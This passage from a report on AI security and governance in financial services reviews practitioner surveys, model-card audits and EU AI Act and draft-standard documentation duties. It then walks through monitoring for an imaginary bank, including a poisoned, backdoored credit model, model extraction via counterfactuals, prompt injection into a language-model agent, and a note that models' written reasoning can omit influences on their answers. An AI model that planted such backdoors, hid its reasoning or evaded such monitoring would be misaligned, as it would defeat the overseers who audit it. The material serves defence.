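Mandatory reporting could fill part of this gap. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms would then have to report some events they would otherwise keep private, but they could report only those they noticed.

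Attacks on explanations are especially hard to find in this kind of record because they need not cause a noticeably wrong decision. To find one, an investigator would need the original input, the displayed explanation and the model version that produced it, and would have to recompute the explanation. None of the attacks described here targeted an explanation, although Proofpoint's header gave the researchers some of the information an explanation can provide.

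### Readiness for attacks in 2020 and 2022

Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer responsible for machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations these were the same person. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity and only two were banks. None were start-ups, and most operated from the United States or Europe.

All 28 organisations considered AI security important, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about deceptive emails and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28.

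Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted attacks, because large companies had released them. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with attacks. Kumar and colleagues also found that security teams could not see what was happening inside machine learning systems, and recommended logging events that could reveal an attack and sending them to the monitoring tools the teams already used. Where nobody records such events, an absence of reported incidents is very weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

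*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but their descriptions included few attacks specific to machine learning.

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack with no direct link to machine learning | 4 |
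| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the third, job seekers gamed a recruitment system by flooding it with submissions. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees were labelling training data for a system they feared would replace them, and they delayed or sabotaged the work.

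The people in the two clearest cases therefore had ordinary access and an obvious motive, and did not need the optimisation methods used in laboratory attacks. A lender might similarly face applicants who share advice on what to enter in a form, or staff who resent a new model.

Respondents often dismissed a threat because they thought an attacker could not reach the data. Fourteen gave this reason for dismissing poisoning, and 11 for dismissing evasion. But the people who sabotaged the labels had access through their jobs, which weakens that reasoning. Another respondent suspected poisoning when a common family of malware distorted a detection model, then traced the problem to a badly configured data filter. Investigators may therefore need records of how data reached the model as well as an explanation of its output.

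The sample probably overstates awareness of these attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited from their own contacts, then messaged members of online machine learning communities, including one for a tool that tests resistance to attack. Nine people looked at the questionnaire but declined because they knew too little or considered the subject irrelevant. Of the participants, 29% said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and only 5% worked in finance or insurance.

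The survey also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it. Ratings of individual threats may therefore partly reflect how alarming a short description sounds.

Organisations that had seen a circumvention, or expected one, differed significantly from others in how many protective measures they had. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show whether experience leads organisations to protect themselves or better monitoring makes them more likely to notice attacks. Neither an organisation's size nor how long it had used machine learning predicted whether a respondent had seen a circumvention.

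### Newer surveys in finance

More recent surveys tend to ask about AI risk in general rather than particular attacks on models. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. According to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*, the report found that 57% of regulators and 50% of firms prioritized "adversarial AI threats", compared with 35% of vendors.

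This gap matters because financial firms increasingly depend on vendors to secure their models. However, "adversarial AI threats" could mean attacks on a firm's models or attacks on the firm by criminals using AI. The news report discusses the finding alongside the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests the second meaning. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from the earlier surveys, whose questions described specific attacks on machine learning.

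The research company FT Longitude worked with Microsoft and SAS, which sells risk management software, to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 18% had fully operational and embedded AI governance, 42% lacked defined kill switches and 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. The sponsors have a commercial interest in results that suggest banks need more governance tools.

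Only 19% of these banks monitored model drift in real time, but that is a demanding standard. The imaginary bank could check daily whether its applicants had changed, but it would have to wait months to learn whether new borrowers repaid. A monthly check might suit its credit model, yet the bank would still fall outside the 19%. Fraud detection needs more frequent checks because criminals can change their methods within hours.

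Sixty-three per cent of the banking leaders said they would accept a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. The question was based on such a trade-off, which Rudin doubts exists. The answers do not show how many banks have made that choice for lending.

### How well UK firms understand their models

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA of 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Among those using AI or planning to use it within three years, 46% reported a "partial understanding" of the technologies they used and 34% a "complete understanding". Firms said they understood third-party models less well than models they had built themselves.

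Many more firms used explanation tools than reported a complete understanding of their AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some explainability method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP. More than half used at least three methods. A firm can run SHAP on a model without knowing how the supplier trained it or how it behaves on unusual inputs. The survey recorded which methods firms used, but not whether they had tested the explanations for faithfulness or resistance to manipulation.

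Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was by far the most common type of model in UK financial firms in 2024, accounting for 32% of reported AI uses. Many of the experiments on neural networks, including those on gradient smoothing, therefore have little relevance to the models these firms used most.

The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received 196 responses. According to Legal 500, 86% of the responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but changes in the respondents and questions make the comparison uncertain. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

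Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed, compared with 24% for third-party systems. These figures cannot show whether understanding has improved since 2024, because firms in the earlier survey rated their understanding across all their AI.

Third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. If the imaginary bank did the same, it would accept its supplier's statement that the language model resists prompt injection. A contract can entitle the bank to compensation or an audit, but a validator cannot use it to determine whether an attack would succeed.

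The totals for AI systems mainly reflect the largest firms. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so their purchasing decisions could largely determine the 53% figure. The share of firms that depend on suppliers for important models may be quite different.

The survey was also voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while it was still open. Firms with active AI programmes had more to report and may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to describe their controls favourably.

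A firm can have an AI policy that some of its models don't follow. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of UK respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. In the international survey sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, 92% of banking leaders said that at least one language model in their institution had been developed or operated outside formal governance. The samples differ, but the same bank could fit both findings, for example if its policy covers all AI and one department adopts a language model without approval.

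The FCA's own observations partly check what firms report. *AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) describes examples the FCA published in October from its supervision and other contact with firms. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Others had no formal process for testing and approving AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made their systems harder to audit. The FCA did not say how common these problems were, so its examples cannot be used to correct the survey percentages.

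### Audits of model cards

Researchers rarely have access to banks' internal records, so most audits of documentation examine model cards. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that describes the model's purpose, training, performance and limits. Many of the audited cards come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The audits are therefore most relevant to a bank that builds on a public model, as it might for its payslip summariser.

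*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 60% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face had no model card. It also examined a sample of 378 cards, checking whether each expected section was present, whether it was empty and whether its content matched its heading. The intended use section was empty in 31% of cases and the training data section in 30%. In 22% of cases, the content of the model details section did not match its heading.

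On average, 17% of the expected sections had matching content. Another 9% were empty and 2% had the wrong content, which implies that about 70% were missing. Counting headings alone would have given a more favourable result than reading the text beneath them.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Models with more downloads generally had longer cards. A bank choosing a popular model is therefore likely to find more documentation, but a long card can still leave out the evaluation a validator needs.

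*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) audited 100 model cards and found information on architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in over 90% of them. About 60% described unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. The high figure for evaluation metrics does not show that documentation has improved since Liang and colleagues' audit, because the newer sample was much smaller and naming a metric is easier than completing a full evaluation section.

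| Audit | Cards examined | Most often documented | Least often documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The State of Documentation Practices* | 378 | Model details, training data, intended use | Ethical considerations, caveats |
| Liang and colleagues | About 32,000 | Training | Environmental impact, limitations, evaluation |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | Architecture, metrics, computing requirements | Interpretability |

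Transparency is also uneven among the largest developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes to the criteria and the companies included. A high score does not mean that a model is secure.

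None of these audits tested whether the statements in the documents were true. Suppose a developer reports in a model card that a model kept 94% of its accuracy under attack. An auditor can confirm that the figure appears under the right heading. To check the figure itself, the auditor would need the same version of the model, the test data, the attack the developer used and the limit on how much it could change each input. Without these details, even a correct figure could be useless for comparing two models.

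Language models are making documents easier to produce. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested model cards that a language model wrote from each model's accompanying files. Many more sections stayed empty when the language model did not have the model's research paper. These empty sections are useful because they show that information was missing. If a language model filled them with plausible text instead, an audit based on completeness would score the card higher even though it was less reliable.

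### Feared attacks and documented attacks

The surveys by Kumar and by Grosse suggest that practitioners' fears did not closely match the attacks they described. Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Grosse and colleagues first asked about security challenges without naming any attack, then asked about circumventions respondents had seen.

| Attack | Organisations most concerned (Kumar) | Unprompted mentions (Grosse) | Incidents described (Grosse) |
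|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10, plus 4 for backdoors | 7 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 3 | Not reported | 0 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Respondents in both surveys were most concerned about poisoning, but slightly more of the described incidents involved evasion than poisoning. There are too few incidents to establish which attack is more common, especially as two of the evasion reports may have been accidents. Kumar and colleagues' published counts are also inexact, since they add up to 29 choices from 28 organisations when the remaining category is included.

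Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain the concern about poisoning. One financial technology company feared a similar attack on its product recommendation system. Such memorable cases can draw attention away from less visible attacks. Evasion may produce a bad loan or an unwanted email that someone can investigate, but extraction and membership inference attacks can succeed without causing any wrong output. The absence of such incidents from Grosse and colleagues' survey is therefore weak evidence that they did not happen.

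Neither survey includes explanations as a separate target. Kumar and colleagues listed 11 attacks and Grosse and colleagues asked about five real ones, but none consisted of falsifying an explanation. A respondent who had seen such an attack could have described it in a free-text answer but had no matching category to select.

Model cards have a similar gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* groups their contents into 11 categories, including safety evaluation, limitations and interpretability, but has no separate category for resistance to attack. A developer could still report adversarial tests under safety or limitations, but they are harder for a bank to find and compare there.

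Even a complete model card might not have revealed the flaws at Proofpoint or in Copilot, because both lay in the surrounding system. Proofpoint's scores were exposed in email headers, and Copilot's problem involved the messages it read and the data it could access. A bank would need to test what its own installation disclosed to outsiders, but Lewis Silkin reports that leakage testing was significantly less common among UK firms than human approval or checks on vendors before deployment.

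## What practitioners are expected to document and monitor

A governance file holds the records that show how an organisation built, tested and controls a model. The imaginary bank's file for its credit model should let a validator, a supervisor or a court reconstruct what the model did and check the bank's statements about it. Law requires some of these records, draft standards describe others in more detail, and the rest are only recommended.

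### The governance file for the credit model

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system into service and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. This duty and the other high-risk requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

| Item in the file | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, version, design logic and trade-offs | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | EU law |
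| Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Annex IV | EU law |
| Aids that help loan officers interpret scores | Annex IV | EU law |
| Test methods, metrics and signed, dated reports | Annex IV | EU law |
| Cybersecurity measures | Annex IV | EU law |
| Automatic logs | Articles 12 and 19 | EU law |
| Detailed rules for logs | prEN 18229-1 | Draft standard |
| Threats, attack tests and acceptance criteria | prEN 18282 | Draft standard |
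| Monitoring plan for the model in use | Article 72 and Annex IV | EU law |
| Reports of serious incidents | Article 73 | EU law |
| Monitoring in production | NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.4 | Voluntary advice |
| Evaluation of security and resilience | NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.7 | Voluntary advice |
| Explanation and validation of the model | NIST AI RMF, Measure 2.9 | Voluntary advice |
| Plan for withdrawing and replacing the model | Burt and colleagues | Advice |
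| Tests of the explanation method | The experiments on explanations | Advice |

Annex IV requires the provider to document the reasons for its decisions as well as their results. It must describe the trade-offs it made, so the bank can record how much accuracy it gained by choosing an ensemble of decision trees over a scorecard. It must also justify its performance metrics. If the bank measures accuracy under attack, it should explain why its metric would expose a useless model that approves everyone.

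Annex IV requires the documentation to assess what deployers need to interpret the system's output. It doesn't require an assessment of whether an explanation is faithful or how easily someone could manipulate it, so a bank could describe its SHAP display in full without ever testing it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, is voluntary and sets no pass marks. A US validator may still find its Measure 2.7 useful, because SR 26-2 does not explicitly call for adversarial tests.

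Financial institutions can keep the AI Act documentation and logs with the records that EU financial services law already requires. The amending regulation of July 2026 gives smaller lenders some relief by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Anyone preparing the documentation should work from the amended Act, and the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

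### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

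Six months is a short time to keep a credit model's logs. If a bank approves a manipulated application in January, deletes the log in July, and the borrower stops paying in October, the bank can't use the log to check which inputs produced the approval. CEN's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), would tie retention to the type of harm. When a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify and attribute the harm. The bank would need to decide whether a wrongful refusal counts as irreversible harm, for example if an applicant loses a house purchase because of it.

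CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's operation to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This could help inspectors detect an owner who shows them one model and uses another on customers, but a dishonest owner could also falsify the system's log. The owner could strengthen the evidence by giving an outside party a cryptographic hash of each approved model file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

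A useful log entry for a credit decision contains the exact inputs and their sources, the model version, the score, the cut-off, the explanation shown and the loan officer's action. An investigator who has only the score and the decision cannot rerun the case. The CEN draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. If the nightly file of salary payments fails to arrive and the model uses yesterday's figures, the log should record both facts.

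Long retention creates a privacy risk because the entries contain personal data and the explanations may reveal more. Data protection law limits how long the bank can keep this data. The bank can separate names from model inputs, restrict access, and delete entries once the loan and any likely dispute have ended.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18282) from two of Europe's official standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, sets out a sequence of tasks for addressing the attacks listed in Article 15. The provider determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks matter. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the work.

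The example below applies the sequence to model extraction through counterfactual explanations. The entries are illustrative and do not come from the draft.

| Step | Entry in the bank's file |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Brokers can request decisions and counterfactuals for many customers |
| Vulnerability | Each counterfactual marks a point close to the cut-off |
| Threat | A broker helps a rival train a copy of the model |
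| Risk | The copy helps fraudsters prepare false applications |
| Prevent | Brokers receive written reasons without exact amounts |
| Detect | An alert finds brokers with many requests and few completed loans |
| Respond | The bank suspends the broker's access and preserves the logs |
| Resolve | The bank closes the leak and retrains the model |
| Control | Checks on salary payments limit what fraudsters can do with a copy |
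| Test | A team with a broker's access tries to copy the model |
| Acceptance criterion | After 500 requests, the copy agrees with the model on less than 80% of test cases |

The acceptance criterion needs a baseline. If the bank approves 70% of applicants, a program that always answers "approve" agrees with the model 70% of the time. A limit of 80% therefore allows the attacker to gain ten percentage points, while a limit of 65% would be impossible to meet. The bank should set the limit before it runs the test, or it may be tempted to choose one that the model has already met.

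The draft has a separate subclause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A test result means little without these assumptions. The bank should report separate results for attacks by a broker, someone using the public form, and an employee who has the model file.

The draft's definitions affect how the bank should sort its tests. An applicant who overstates income by half would fall under "model evasion", which has no size limit, rather than "adversarial example", which requires a small perturbation. "Data poisoning" includes data the system retrieves or receives while in use, so a letter planted in a document store might count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The bank should choose one category for its incident counts and record the other as a cross-reference.

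The draft counts membership inference and model extraction as confidentiality attacks and describes them as exploiting observable outputs. Explanations are observable outputs, so attacks that use them seem to fall within the draft's scope. The draft has no specific clause on falsified explanations, but the bank can list them as a separate threat under the general aim of protecting outputs from unauthorised changes.

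If a technique in the draft is not reasonably attainable for a model, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. For example, activation clustering needs a neural network, so the bank cannot use it on its decision trees. It could instead compare every training label with the loan ledger and retrain without suspicious records. A good justification would name the omitted technique, explain why it doesn't fit, report a test of the replacement and state the remaining risk.

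This flexibility is sensible because methods change quickly, but it leaves much to the provider's judgement. For credit scoring, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance before launch, without review by an outside certification body. A weak justification might therefore go unchallenged until an authority asks for the documentation.

The draft covers only AI-specific security, so ordinary server protection belongs elsewhere. Its annex on organisational controls is informative, so following it is optional. Limits on who may edit the training table are an important defence against data poisoning by employees, and the bank should document them whether or not the final standard requires it.

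*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness test must specify which aspect of performance should remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. It criticizes the planned standards for not giving providers the range of technical options they need for their particular uses, data and models. The paper appeared before the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 and covers robustness assessment more broadly, so its criticism does not necessarily apply to every clause of that draft.

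### The status of the European standards

Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Following a draft standard does not give a provider this presumption of conformity.

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the public enquiry on prEN 18282 as open until 15 July 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development that month in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome of the enquiry by early December 2026. The bank can use the draft to organise its work, but should record which edition it used and expect changes.

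Under an exceptional procedure adopted in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on key AI Act standards if the enquiry result is positive. They would then address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a first edition could contain problems that reviewers had already reported.

The related prEN 18229 series covers logging, explanation and robustness. Its numbering has changed, and some published guidance still uses the old scheme.

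| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry from 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, with a German draft listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

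The dates for human oversight come from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Its entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes transparency. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, also uses the old title, so anyone who follows its reference to Part 2 will now find a standard on a different subject.

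EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be cited. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its application date as 14 October 2026. A quality management system sets out who does what and how. A provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still have a model that is easy to evade, because Article 15 is a separate requirement.

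Late standards were also a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in standards and national arrangements. The robustness project began only 16 months before the rules take effect for credit scoring, so the bank shouldn't wait for that project before designing its own tests.

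### The record for an explanation method

The German engineering association VDE quotes an international definition of explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". The definition doesn't specify who has to understand the result or how they will use the explanation, and both affect which tests a bank should run.

No law or draft standard discussed here prescribes a complete record for an explanation method. The experiments suggest recording the following fields, which are filled in for the attribution that loan officers see.

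| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Audience and purpose | Loan officers, to identify scores that need closer review |
| Method and version | SHAP for decision trees, with the software version and settings |
| Baseline | A stored sample of 1,000 applicants from 2026 |
| Faithfulness test | Replace top-ranked facts with baseline values and measure the change in score |
| Stability test | Make small, realistic changes that barely affect the score and compare the top three facts |
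| Known failures | Does not predict the effect of higher income; may divide credit unpredictably between related features |
| Access | Officers see the main factors, applicants see written reasons and validators see everything |

The bank needs a separate record for each use of an explanation, even when the same software produces them all. It should test a counterfactual sent to an applicant by entering the proposed change and confirming that the model approves the application. For a US refusal notice, it has to check that the stated reasons are factors the model used. An attribution produced for a loan officer can pass its own tests and still fail either of these checks.

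The bank should give the baseline its own version number. As in the three-feature example, a new baseline can reverse a feature's attribution even when the model and the application are unchanged. Unless the bank recorded the new baseline, an investigator might mistake the reversal for an attack.

To test faithfulness, the bank should replace highly ranked facts, separately replace randomly chosen ones, and compare the effects. If the effects are the same, the ranking is not informative. This test can create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a high salary and no employer, so validators should also examine changes that could happen in practice.

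The bank might require the top three facts in an explanation to stay the same in 95% of stability tests, though no supervisor has set that figure. It would be too strict where two measures of income can swap places harmlessly, and too lenient if postcode disappeared from the explanation in the other 5%. The file should therefore include examples of failures as well as the overall rate.

The access field implements the tiered disclosure described earlier. It should also list who may change the explanation tool, since an employee with that access could alter what loan officers see without changing the credit model.

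### Monitoring signals

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation. For each signal, the plan should state who receives alerts, what limit triggers them and what action to take. The bank can combine several signals.

Input drift is a change in the applicants' data compared with the training data. Credit analysts often measure it with the population stability index, or PSI:

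PSI = Σ(a − e)·ln(a/e)

Practitioners divide a feature into bands. For each band, e is the expected share of applicants and a is the actual share. Suppose 50% of applicants in the training data were in a low-income band, 30% in a middle band and 20% in a high band, and this month's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
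| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major change, so the value of 0.063 would raise no alert. But with 10,000 applications and a much larger training set, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.0002. The shift is almost certainly real, even if it is too small to concern the bank.

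The index is much worse at detecting a small attack. Suppose the 10,000 applications would have matched the expected shares exactly, but 20 fraudsters move themselves from the low band to the high band. The shares become 0.498, 0.3 and 0.202, and the PSI is about 0.00003, roughly a seventh of the average that chance produces. About 1,270 applicants would have to make the same move before the index reached 0.1. If the fraudsters changed their incomes without leaving their bands, the index would not change.

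Attribution drift is a change in a model's explanations over time. Monitoring it adds little for the linear credit score, because the attributions change only when the inputs do. An ensemble of trees can use a feature differently in different parts of the population, so attributions may reveal a change that input averages miss. A small attack can still be hidden by averaging, so the bank should also look for individual approvals that depend mainly on a normally unimportant feature, such as the employer's name.

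Scoring and explaining the same set of reference applications every day helps the bank separate changes in the applicants from changes in the software. If the results change, someone has altered the model, the explanation tool, its baseline or the surrounding software. For explanation methods that sample at random, the bank has to keep the random settings the same for every run.

Query patterns can reveal that someone is preparing an attack. Query volume is a weak signal, because attacks that use counterfactuals can succeed with few queries. More useful signs are repeated applications that differ in one value, or a broker who requests many explanations but completes few loans. The bank should count requests by verified identity rather than by account. A customer comparing loan sizes will produce similar patterns, so the bank should review an alert before blocking anyone.

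Data provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it. The bank can compare hashes of the approved training tables with hashes of the tables used in training, and check labels against the loan ledger. These checks can find 20 altered records that have no visible effect on accuracy or PSI, but not records that were already false when they entered the ledger.

An override is a loan officer's decision to reject the model's recommendation. A sudden increase in overrides may mean officers have noticed a fault in the model, while a rate near zero may reflect automation bias. The bank should record the officer's reason and later compare repayment on overridden approvals with the model's predictions. If one branch repeatedly overrides refusals for the same broker, that may point to collusion.

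Complaints add information the model doesn't have. For example, an applicant's report that a refusal letter cites a debt they repaid years ago could expose bad data or a false explanation. Fraudsters don't complain about wrongful approvals, so complaints mostly reveal errors that hurt applicants.

### One alert from detection to revalidation

Suppose the bank has deployed the poisoned credit model described earlier, which approves anyone who lists an obscure employer. A monitoring program compares approval rates across employers. The model approved 13 of the 14 applicants who named the same small company, compared with 60% of applicants overall.

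If the approvals were independent, chance would produce at least 13 approvals out of 14 about 0.8% of the time. That looks unusual for one employer, but if the program examines 2,000 employers with 14 applicants each, it will produce about 16 such alerts by chance. An honest company with well-paid staff could also trigger an alert, so the bank needs further evidence before it accuses anybody.

The analyst first preserves the logs, the model file and the training table. Rerunning the 13 approved applications reproduces their logged scores, which makes it less likely that the logs or model were changed afterward. The attributions rank the employer as the most influential input in every case. When the analyst replaces the company with an ordinary employer and leaves everything else unchanged, the model refuses 11 of the 13.

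This test shows that the model depends heavily on the employer's name, but the provenance records are needed to see why. One staff account added 40 training records in one evening, all naming the company and labelled as repaid, and none has a matching loan in the ledger.

The bank suspends automatic approvals and considers returning to the previous model version. It has to repeat the employer test on that version, which may have been trained on the same records. If the old version fails too, loan officers can use a simple scorecard during the investigation. The bank keeps the original model in secure storage as evidence.

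Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

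Thirteen fraudulent loans might not qualify as a serious incident under the AI Act, which defines one as serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A backdoor that made the model refuse members of a protected group could be such a breach. Under Article 73, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights law, so a model failure can be serious for the bank without leading to a report under the Act.

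Other deadlines may come sooner. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that classifies a technology incident as major must notify its supervisor within four hours of that decision, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. Under the GDPR, the bank normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach that may put people at risk. Unauthorised changes to borrowers' records can count as a breach even if nobody outside the bank saw them. The bank's incident plan should have all these assessments start at the same time.

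For revalidation, the bank removes the 40 records and retrains the model. An independent validator repeats the ordinary accuracy tests and the employer test, checks other rare values, and reruns the attacks in the security file. The explanation method also needs new tests because the model has changed. If the new version passes, the validator records the remaining risks and approves its return to service.

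The bank then reviews the loans and any refusals the corrupted model may have caused. It updates the technical documentation, removes the staff account's access and adds rare employers to the regular tests. It should also record how many other employer alerts were false, because analysts who face 16 false alarms for every real attack may soon stop investigating alerts properly.

### Vendor models and language-model agents

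Buying a model changes the bank's legal role. If the bank uses a vendor's credit system without substantially modifying it or selling it under its own name, the bank is normally the deployer and the vendor is the provider. The vendor writes the technical documentation. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls, and report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities.

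If the bank instead builds a vendor's component into its own high-risk system, it remains the provider of that system. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the bank to describe the pre-trained systems and tools it used and how it changed them. Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components.

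The bank's agreement with a vendor should require the vendor to give notice of every model change and provide access to relevant logs. The bank should run its reference applications before and after each update, because an update may improve average performance but alter decisions for one group. If the vendor refuses to disclose training data, the bank has to record that it could not check for poisoning. The bank can use a vendor's certificate to support that part of the file, but it still has to run tests in its own software.

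Practitioners should record a language-model agent's actions as well as its answers. If the bank lets its payslip summariser request missing documents and update an applicant's income, the log should contain the documents the agent read, the instructions and model version it used, each tool it called, and any human approval. CEN and CENELEC define a system's configuration to include system prompts, execution settings and integrations, so a change to any of them should create a new version.

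An agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. In experiments, language models often failed to mention hints that affected their answers, and they might also fail to mention an injected instruction. An action log records that the agent changed an income figure even if its reasoning does not mention the change. Investigators can then remove the document suspected of containing the instruction and repeat the task in a test environment.

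An agent is also harder to roll back than a credit model, where restoring an older version stops new bad scores. Restoring an older agent does not retrieve emails already sent or reverse payments already made. The bank should limit what the agent can do, require approval for irreversible actions, and test the shutdown procedure. It should store the agent's credentials, the keys that give it access to other systems, separately so that staff can revoke them without shutting down the entire lending service.

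The file has to cover how the models are connected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines classify linked AI systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The summariser and the credit model could therefore form one high-risk system when the summary affects the loan decision. The guidelines are not final, but there is already a technical reason to test the two together. A false income in a summary can reach the credit model from an internal source that appears trustworthy.

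### When documentation becomes paperwork

Critics of governance files worry that staff will fill in forms instead of testing models. The audits of model cards partly support this concern, because many published sections were empty or contained the wrong information. The EU has also accepted part of the argument by simplifying duties for smaller companies. Firms may have little reason to report an unfavourable test result if they write their own files and nobody reviews them.

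More detailed forms would not necessarily help, because a provider can describe every threat in prEN 18282 but choose weak tests for all of them, or have a language model fill in the fields with plausible text.

*Lost in Vagueness* proposes a different remedy, a multi-layered framework that adds context-specific details to general standards. This might prevent vague claims such as "the model is robust". A fair trial would give several teams the same credit model, with faults planted in it, and compare their findings under the general standard and the layered one. If the layered version produced more consistent results and exposed more of the faults, the additional documents would be worth some effort. Consistent results alone would not be enough, since every team could follow the same template and miss the same fault.

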